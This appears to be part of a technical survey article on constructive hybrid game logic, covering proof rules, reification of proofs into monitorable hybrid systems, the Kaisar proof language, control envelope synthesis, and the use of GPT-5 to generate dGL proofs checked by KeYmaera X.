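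With these corrections, Angel can still bring the car to a stop exactly at g, provided that g is positive and Demon may end a cycle early if the car has braked to a standstill. Angel can accelerate for one cycle at the rate min(A, B, g/T²), calculate the braking rate b = v²/(2(g − x)) that stops the car at g, and keep braking at that rate. In the example, if the first cycle lasts one second, the car takes another 99 seconds to reach the goal. This strategy is slow, but it needs no exact comparison and works however Demon times the cycles.

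### Proof rules for motion

The car's motion has a closed-form solution, so the driving proof can substitute x + vt + at²/2 for the position at time t. If Demon controls the duration, Angel must prove her goal for every t he may choose, but if she controls it, she only needs to choose one t and prove her goal for that duration.

Many differential equations have no such formula, and CdGL has rules that don't need one. Differential induction (DI) uses rates of change to prove that a property stays true. In the driving game, x ≥ 0 holds at the start, and x′ = v is never negative, so x ≥ 0 holds throughout. The rule needs differentiable expressions, which excludes min and max where their two arguments cross. A differential cut (DC) proves a property of the motion, then adds it to the condition after the `&` so later steps can use it. Differential weakening (DW) shows that whatever follows from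 this condition holds during the motion.

Differential induction can fail on a true property when a quantity changes in the wrong direction. If x′ = −x and x starts positive, x stays positive but keeps falling, so differential induction on x > 0 fails. A differential ghost (DG) adds a variable that exists only in the proof. In this example, the proof adds y with y′ = y/2 and a starting value chosen so that xy² = 1. The rate of change of xy² is −xy² + xy² = 0, so the product remains 1 and x cannot reach zero. The new equation must be linear in y, because a variable that grew to infinity in finite time would end the motion early and make the proof invalid.

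These rules prove what remains true while Demon controls the clock. The differential variant rule (DV) proves progress when Angel controls it:

```
To prove ⟨x′ = f & ψ⟩φ, find a duration d > 0 and a rate ε > 0 and show:
    the motion can last for time d without violating ψ
    h − g ≥ −dε at the start
    h − g grows at a rate of at least ε
    if ψ holds and h ≥ g, then φ
```

Here g and h can be any two quantities. For example, a vehicle that starts 100 metres from a line and always drives towards it at 5 metres per second or more reaches it within 20 seconds.

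### Playing two strategies against each other

Bohrer and Platzer proved that the rules are sound, meaning that every provable formula has a program of the corresponding type. Their soundness proof is constructive, so it also gives a way to turn a CdGL proof into that program. For the differential equations, they rely on constructive versions of Picard–Lindelöf and the mean value theorem, which links a rate of change to the total change.

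A function called `play` runs the resulting strategies. It takes a game, a starting state, and one strategy for each player, and returns the final state with evidence that both players have achieved their goals. At a free assignment, `play` takes the number from the active player's strategy, stores it in the state and passes it to the other strategy. At a differential equation, it does the same with the duration and the solution, and at a role swap, it exchanges the two strategies. Because `play` must work for all possible goals, the evidence can only come from the strategies.

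It follows directly that constructive games are consistent, meaning that the two players cannot both have winning programs for opposite goals in the same game and state. If one player had a strategy for φ and the other had one for "not φ", `play` would produce a final state in which both hold, which is impossible. It is still possible that neither player has a winning program, as the number game showed.

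`play` needs programs for both Angel and Demon, but a real environment is not a program, so Bohrer and Platzer regard `play` as the core of an interpreter. A tool that controls a machine would have to keep Angel's strategy and treat Demon as a black box whose behaviour it can only observe.

### Unchecked proofs and open arithmetic

Bohrer and Platzer did not machine-check their proofs about CdGL because Coq rejects some of the types they use for loops. Coq accepts a recursive type only if it can easily verify that the definition is monotone, and here monotonicity requires a separate proof. They mention a Scala prototype of the rules in their conference slides, but users had to write proofs in CdGL by hand until *Structured Proofs for Adversarial Cyber-Physical Systems* introduced the proof language Kaisar.

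Arithmetic is another gap. For classical real arithmetic, a program can decide whether any statement built from addition, multiplication, comparisons and quantifiers is true, and provers such as KeYmaera X depend on this. Bohrer and Platzer say it is an open question whether a program can do the same for constructive real arithmetic, so users have to prove arithmetical facts themselves. The extended driving proof uses a rule that accepts any arithmetical fact for which evidence exists, and it supports the individual facts with informal arguments. The overshoot near the goal comes from one of those arguments, which checks only the end of a full cycle.

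The question still seems to be open. Lombardi and Mahboubi (2024), in *Geometric theories for real number algebra without sign test or dependent choice axiom*, call constructive real algebra "not well understood". They point out that most classical algorithms fail because they depend on determining the sign of a number. In the memoir, they develop a draft that Bohrer and Platzer cited for the open problem, and look for axioms that describe the constructive real numbers as completely as possible.

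There are undecidability results for other versions of the real numbers. *Interpreting Intuitionistic Analysis in Intuitionistic Real Algebra* (Erdélyi-Szabó, 2025) shows that, under certain axioms, statements about real numbers can encode statements about arbitrary sequences of whole numbers, and no program can decide all of those. Earlier work had reached the same conclusion for a model by Dana Scott in which each "real number" is a continuous function. But the 2025 proof needs a strengthened form of Kripke's schema, a principle that Bishop's mathematics does not assume, so it does not settle whether the real arithmetic in CdGL is decidable. Decision procedures for restricted kinds of statements also remain possible, and several exist for Scott's model.

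## From a proof to a running controller (2020 to 2026)

A CdGL proof contains a program that plays Angel's strategy, but engineers still have to connect that program to a machine. They can turn only Angel's moves into control code. Demon's moves come from other drivers, the road surface and the machine's own physics, so software can only check that they follow the game's rules.

In a driving model, for example, Demon loses if a control cycle lasts longer than T seconds, so the software checks the clock during each cycle. If a real cycle takes longer, Angel has technically won the game, but the proof no longer covers the car. The software can then only fall back on a cautious action such as braking.

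*Refining Constructive Hybrid Games* introduced reification, which turns a game and a proof into a hybrid system that ModelPlex and VeriPhy could in principle accept.

### The push-pull cart

A cart stands on a track between the positions xl and xr, with Demon on its left and Angel on its right. In each round, Demon pushes or pulls, then Angel pushes or pulls, and the cart moves at a speed equal to the sum of the two forces:

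```
Demon:     L := −1 ∪ L := 1
Angel:     {R := −1 ∪ R := 1}ᵈ
physics:   x′ = L + R & xl ≤ x ≤ xr
```

Angel starts dormant, so Demon decides how long each motion lasts and how many rounds to play. She wants the cart to be at its original position x₀ whenever he stops. She wins by choosing the opposite of his move, which keeps the speed at 0. Reifying this proof gives the following system, where "physics" stands for the motion above:

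```
{ {L := −1;  R := 1;   physics}
∪ {L := 1;   R := −1;  physics} }*
```

Angel no longer has any choices here, but Demon still has all of his. The physics appears twice because the construction follows the proof, which has a separate case for each of Demon's two moves.

Reification treats the other parts of a game in the same way:

| In the game | In the hybrid system |
|---|---|
| Angel picks a number, {x := *}ᵈ | x := f, where f is the value named in the proof |
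| Demon picks a number, x := * | unchanged |
| Angel must pass a test | nothing, because the proof shows that she passes |
| Demon must pass a test | the same test, which software can monitor |
| the proof splits into cases | one branch for each case, each behind a test |
| Angel controls a loop | a loop with tests that force it to continue until her measure runs out |

If two cases of a split overlap, as they do when Angel compares real numbers with a tolerance, the system may take either branch.

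### What the hybrid system guarantees

Suppose a proof shows [α]φ and reification produces S. Bohrer and Platzer proved three theorems about S:

- S is a hybrid system, so it contains no role swaps.
- [S]φ is provable, so S has the property that Angel's strategy was meant to ensure.
- S refines α, which means that [S]ψ implies [α]ψ for every postcondition ψ.

Bohrer and Platzer point out that no trivial construction meets all three requirements, though any two are easy to satisfy. The impossible test `?false` is a system, and every box formula about it is true because no run gets past the test. But it does not refine the cart game, because one of those formulas says that the cart ends five units to the right of x₀, which Angel cannot achieve in the game. The unchanged game satisfies the theorems about φ and refinement but is not a system. If Angel always played R := 1, the result would be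 a system that refines the game, but the cart would move whenever Demon also chose 1.

Refinement also lets engineers add goals later. In a game, Angel may have one strategy that achieves φ and another that achieves ψ, but none that achieves both. If the system S that results from her proof of [α]φ also satisfies ψ, the same strategy achieves both, so [α](φ ∧ ψ) holds.

The theorem about φ concerns safety. For a hybrid system, [S]φ means that φ holds at the end of every completed run. It does not guarantee that any run finishes, so it can hold even if the controller stalls halfway to its destination. Angel's original proof may well show that she arrives, but anyone who generates code from S has to preserve that progress separately.

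Reification is also limited to system-test games, in which tests and the conditions on motion may contain arithmetic and box formulas about hybrid systems, but not formulas about games. Otherwise, a player could pass a test by assuming that some other game can be won, and the construction might have to copy that game into its output. Most control models test only numbers, so they meet this restriction. Bohrer and Platzer did not machine-check these theorems or their earlier results on CdGL.

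### Monitoring motion that never matches the model

The cart proof can handle the motion by solving the differential equation. Reification then keeps the equation, and a monitor based on it requires the machine to follow the equation exactly, which no real machine does.

If the proof uses an invariant instead, reification replaces the motion with any change that respects the invariant. For the cart, this is

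```
x := *;  x′ := *;  ?(xl ≤ x ≤ xr ∧ x = x₀)
```

The monitor can then check only the cart's position, without tracking how it moved. But a sensor with finite precision cannot confirm that x equals x₀ exactly, and Bohrer and Platzer note that inequalities are easier to monitor.

For example, suppose a car is 20 metres from an obstacle, drives at 10 metres per second and can choose a new speed after at most one second. After a tenth of a second, the equation predicts a remaining distance of exactly 19 metres. If the wheels slip and the distance is 19.01 metres, an exact monitor raises an alarm, although the car is safer than predicted. An invariant proof might require only that the remaining distance be at least the speed multiplied by the time left in the cycle, which is 9 metres here. A monitor based on that invariant accepts the slip, and it is still safe because the proof used nothing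 stronger than the invariant.

The person who writes the proof therefore influences how often the monitor intervenes. If the monitor is too strict, they can revise the proof to rely on weaker assumptions about the motion.

### Kaisar, a language for strategies and proofs

In 2021, Bohrer and Platzer presented Kaisar, the first proof language and proof checker for CdGL, at the embedded software conference EMSOFT.

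A Kaisar user starts by writing Angel's strategy rather than a game. The strategy looks like an ordinary program, with Demon's choices left open. The user annotates it, using a question mark to introduce an assumption that Demon must satisfy and an exclamation mark to introduce a claim that Angel must prove. Kaisar checks the claims and works out a game and a postcondition for which the strategy wins. If the user has a different game in mind, Kaisar can check whether the theorem carries over to it by refinement. This check always finishes, but it can miss a valid refinement.

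Kaisar sends some arithmetical statements to the mathematics software Mathematica, which reasons classically. Since the decidability of constructive real arithmetic is an open question, Kaisar sends only statements from a class for which classical and constructive truth agree. These statements may contain "or" and "there exists" in their assumptions but not in their conclusions. For example, the class includes "if x = 0 or x = 1, then x ≥ 0" but not "x ≤ 0 or x ≥ 0", because Angel would have to determine which side of the second statement holds. For statements outside the class, Kaisar or the user must first apply other proof steps.

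One of the paper's examples is a reach-avoid proof for a vehicle that can change its speed instantly. In every cycle, Angel chooses the speed that would bring the vehicle to the goal in the maximum cycle time T. Demon may end the cycle early, but not before T/2, so each cycle at least halves the remaining distance. A vehicle that starts 100 metres away comes within half a metre of the goal after at most eight cycles and never passes it.

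Bohrer and Platzer compared Kaisar with Bellerophon, the proof language of KeYmaera X, on driving and ground-robot models from earlier work. They started with a simple car on a straight road and extended it four times, then translated two larger models with curved motion. The table gives the combined length of model and proof in lines:

| Model | Bellerophon | Kaisar |
|---|---|---|
| car on a straight road | 15 | 7 |
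| with a safeguard around its controller | 42 | 10 |
| with a loop limited by time | 39 | 9 |
| with a reach-avoid goal | 28 | 15 |
| with disturbances to its speed | 29 | 16 |
| curved motion with inexact sensing and control | 88 | 62 |
| ground robot following waypoints and speed limits | 294 | 491 |

The four extensions required 24 new or changed lines in Kaisar and 73 in Bellerophon. The waypoint model is longer in Kaisar because the language did not allow case distinctions inside the conditions on a motion, so the proof had to repeat some steps. (The 294 for Bellerophon is a count of proof steps, which would fill at least 340 lines.)

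These numbers are modest evidence that Kaisar saves work. Its designers wrote the Kaisar proofs themselves, and they warn that line counts are an imperfect measure of productivity. The comparison covered only proofs and involved no driving.

### Safeguards around untrusted controllers

The controllers that engineers most want to use are often the hardest to verify. Kabra (2024), in *Verified Control Envelope Synthesis for Hybrid Systems*, observes that most industrial controllers are too complex for formal verification. A learned controller, such as a neural network, is an extreme case. Like ModelPlex, Kaisar allows engineers to leave such a controller unverified and put a verified safeguard around it:

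```
each cycle:
    wanted := *                                  (the controller's proposal)
    if wanted is within the car's limits and
       the car could still stop in time after T seconds:
                      a := wanted
    else:             a := −B                    (full braking)
    {x′ = v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ T}     (Demon picks the duration)
```

The proof treats the controller's proposal as one of Demon's moves. Because the proof assumes nothing about how the controller produced the proposal, the theorem still holds if the controller malfunctions or an attacker takes it over. Angel's strategy consists only of the test and the fallback.

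For the test, the user writes that the braking condition must hold T seconds later. Kaisar solves the equations of motion and converts this into the inequality from the driving game. The condition must also require that the speed then is not negative. A shorter example in the same paper omits this requirement, so it allows the same overshoot as the exact-arrival strategy in *Constructive Hybrid Games*, and its safety claim is false. Bohrer and Platzer report testing Kaisar on all the paper's examples, so the printed example may differ from the one they checked.

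Bohrer took the last step, from Kaisar to code, in her doctoral thesis, *Practical End-to-End Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021). According to the Kaisar paper, Chapter 8 of the thesis presents a synthesis tool with an approach similar to VeriPhy's. On her project page, *Constructive Hybrid Games in Game Logic*, Bohrer describes the follow-up work as more robust and suitable for a wider range of models. The ground-robot and AirSim tests she describes on VeriPhy's WPI page used the earlier tool for hybrid systems, so they do not show how well the constructive version works.

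### Finding the strategy automatically

Proof-based synthesis works for any model that someone can prove correct, including models with nonlinear motion and no time limit, but finding the proof can take an expert days. Automatic methods avoid this work, usually by restricting the models they handle, replacing continuous quantities with a finite number of cases, or using a search that may fail.

Platzer and colleagues have since worked on automatic synthesis for models that used to need manual proofs. Their method produces a control envelope, which specifies every action a controller may safely take in each situation. A train operator can then choose the most fuel-efficient safe action, or let a learned controller choose. The envelope should be as permissive as possible, since a narrow one would override the controller more often than necessary.

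*CESAR* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2023) starts from a sketch of a controller. The engineer lists the possible actions and the equations of motion but leaves blank the conditions under which each action is allowed. The algorithm then looks for conditions that guarantee safety and exclude as little as possible. For a car that can only accelerate or brake fully, the condition for accelerating could be that the car can still stop in time after accelerating for a full cycle. The best possible conditions correspond to the states from which the controller can win a game in dGL. That description can't be used directly as a test, so CESAR replaces the game with simpler ones that are harder for the controller to win. Any condition that suffices in a harder game is also safe in the original.

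In *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to all games in dGL, including those with liveness and reach-avoid goals. They define a subvalue map, which assigns a formula to each point in the game. Each formula describes states from which Angel can still win, and she may take any action that leads to a state where the next formula holds.

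In their example, Angel has to keep a position x above zero. In each round, she either adds a to the speed v as often as she likes, or lowers v by 1 and picks a new a. Demon then lets x change at the rate v for as long as he wants. The method finds that Angel can win if x > 0 and either v ≥ 0 or a > 0. She may lower v only if v ≥ 1. For example, if v = 2 and a = −1, she may lower v by 1 or add a up to two times, but a third addition would make v negative and leave her no safe way to continue.

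A most permissive map exists for every game, because each formula can express that Angel can win from that point. Such a formula may be impossible to evaluate while a machine is running. Kabra and colleagues therefore look for maps whose conditions a program can check quickly, even though this excludes some winning actions.

All of this work uses dGL rather than the constructive logics. It avoids uncomputable strategies by requiring formulas that are easy to check. But unlike a constructive proof, an envelope may state that a suitable number exists without providing a way to compute it, so the controller has to supply a candidate to check. Envelope conditions also compare real numbers, so exact tests on them need the same care as Angel's comparisons in CdGL.

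### Letting a language model write the proof

Language models have begun to reduce the human effort that proof-based methods require. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (2026), Kabra, Laurent and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) to write dGL proofs. The model analyses the game and proposes a proof, which KeYmaera X checks. If the check fails, the model summarises what went wrong and tries again. A bad suggestion wastes time and money, but KeYmaera X will not accept it as a proof.

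They tried this on five problems: predator and prey populations, a train with air brakes, a chemical reaction, a nuclear power plant's cooling system, and a nonlinear electrical oscillator. KeYmaera X could not prove any of them automatically. With GPT-5, it proved all five within a budget of 24 dollars per problem. When the model received the full history of failed attempts instead of a summary, it solved only two. A human expert had needed three days for the cooling system. Two sets of four parallel runs each found a proof in under 50 minutes, for less than 13 dollars in total.

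For synthesis, the engineer describes the desired behaviour in ordinary language. GPT-5 guesses the difficult formulas in the subvalue map, and KeYmaera X or the solver Z3 checks them. This method produced correct envelopes for four of the five problems within a budget of ten dollars each, whereas the 2025 tool solved none without custom additions. The unsolved problem appears to be the cooling system, the only one that used up its budget.

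The predator–prey proof shows how close such a proof can come to a constructive one. A forest department wants to keep both populations above a minimum, but can only add animals at unpredictable intervals. The populations x and y follow

```
x′ = ax − bxy     (prey)
y′ = dxy − gy     (predators)
```

and stay constant at x = g/d and y = a/b. GPT-5's proof tells Angel to add g/d − x prey and a/b − y predators, which works if neither population is too large at the start. These are explicit, computable moves, so a strategy can be read directly from this proof, although dGL does not guarantee this for every proof.

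In a real forest, a small counting error would make the populations cycle around the constant values instead of staying at them. The prey would sometimes exceed g/d, and the department could not correct this because it can only add animals. A more practical proof would use an invariant with some margin, like the inequalities that let reified monitors tolerate imperfect motion.
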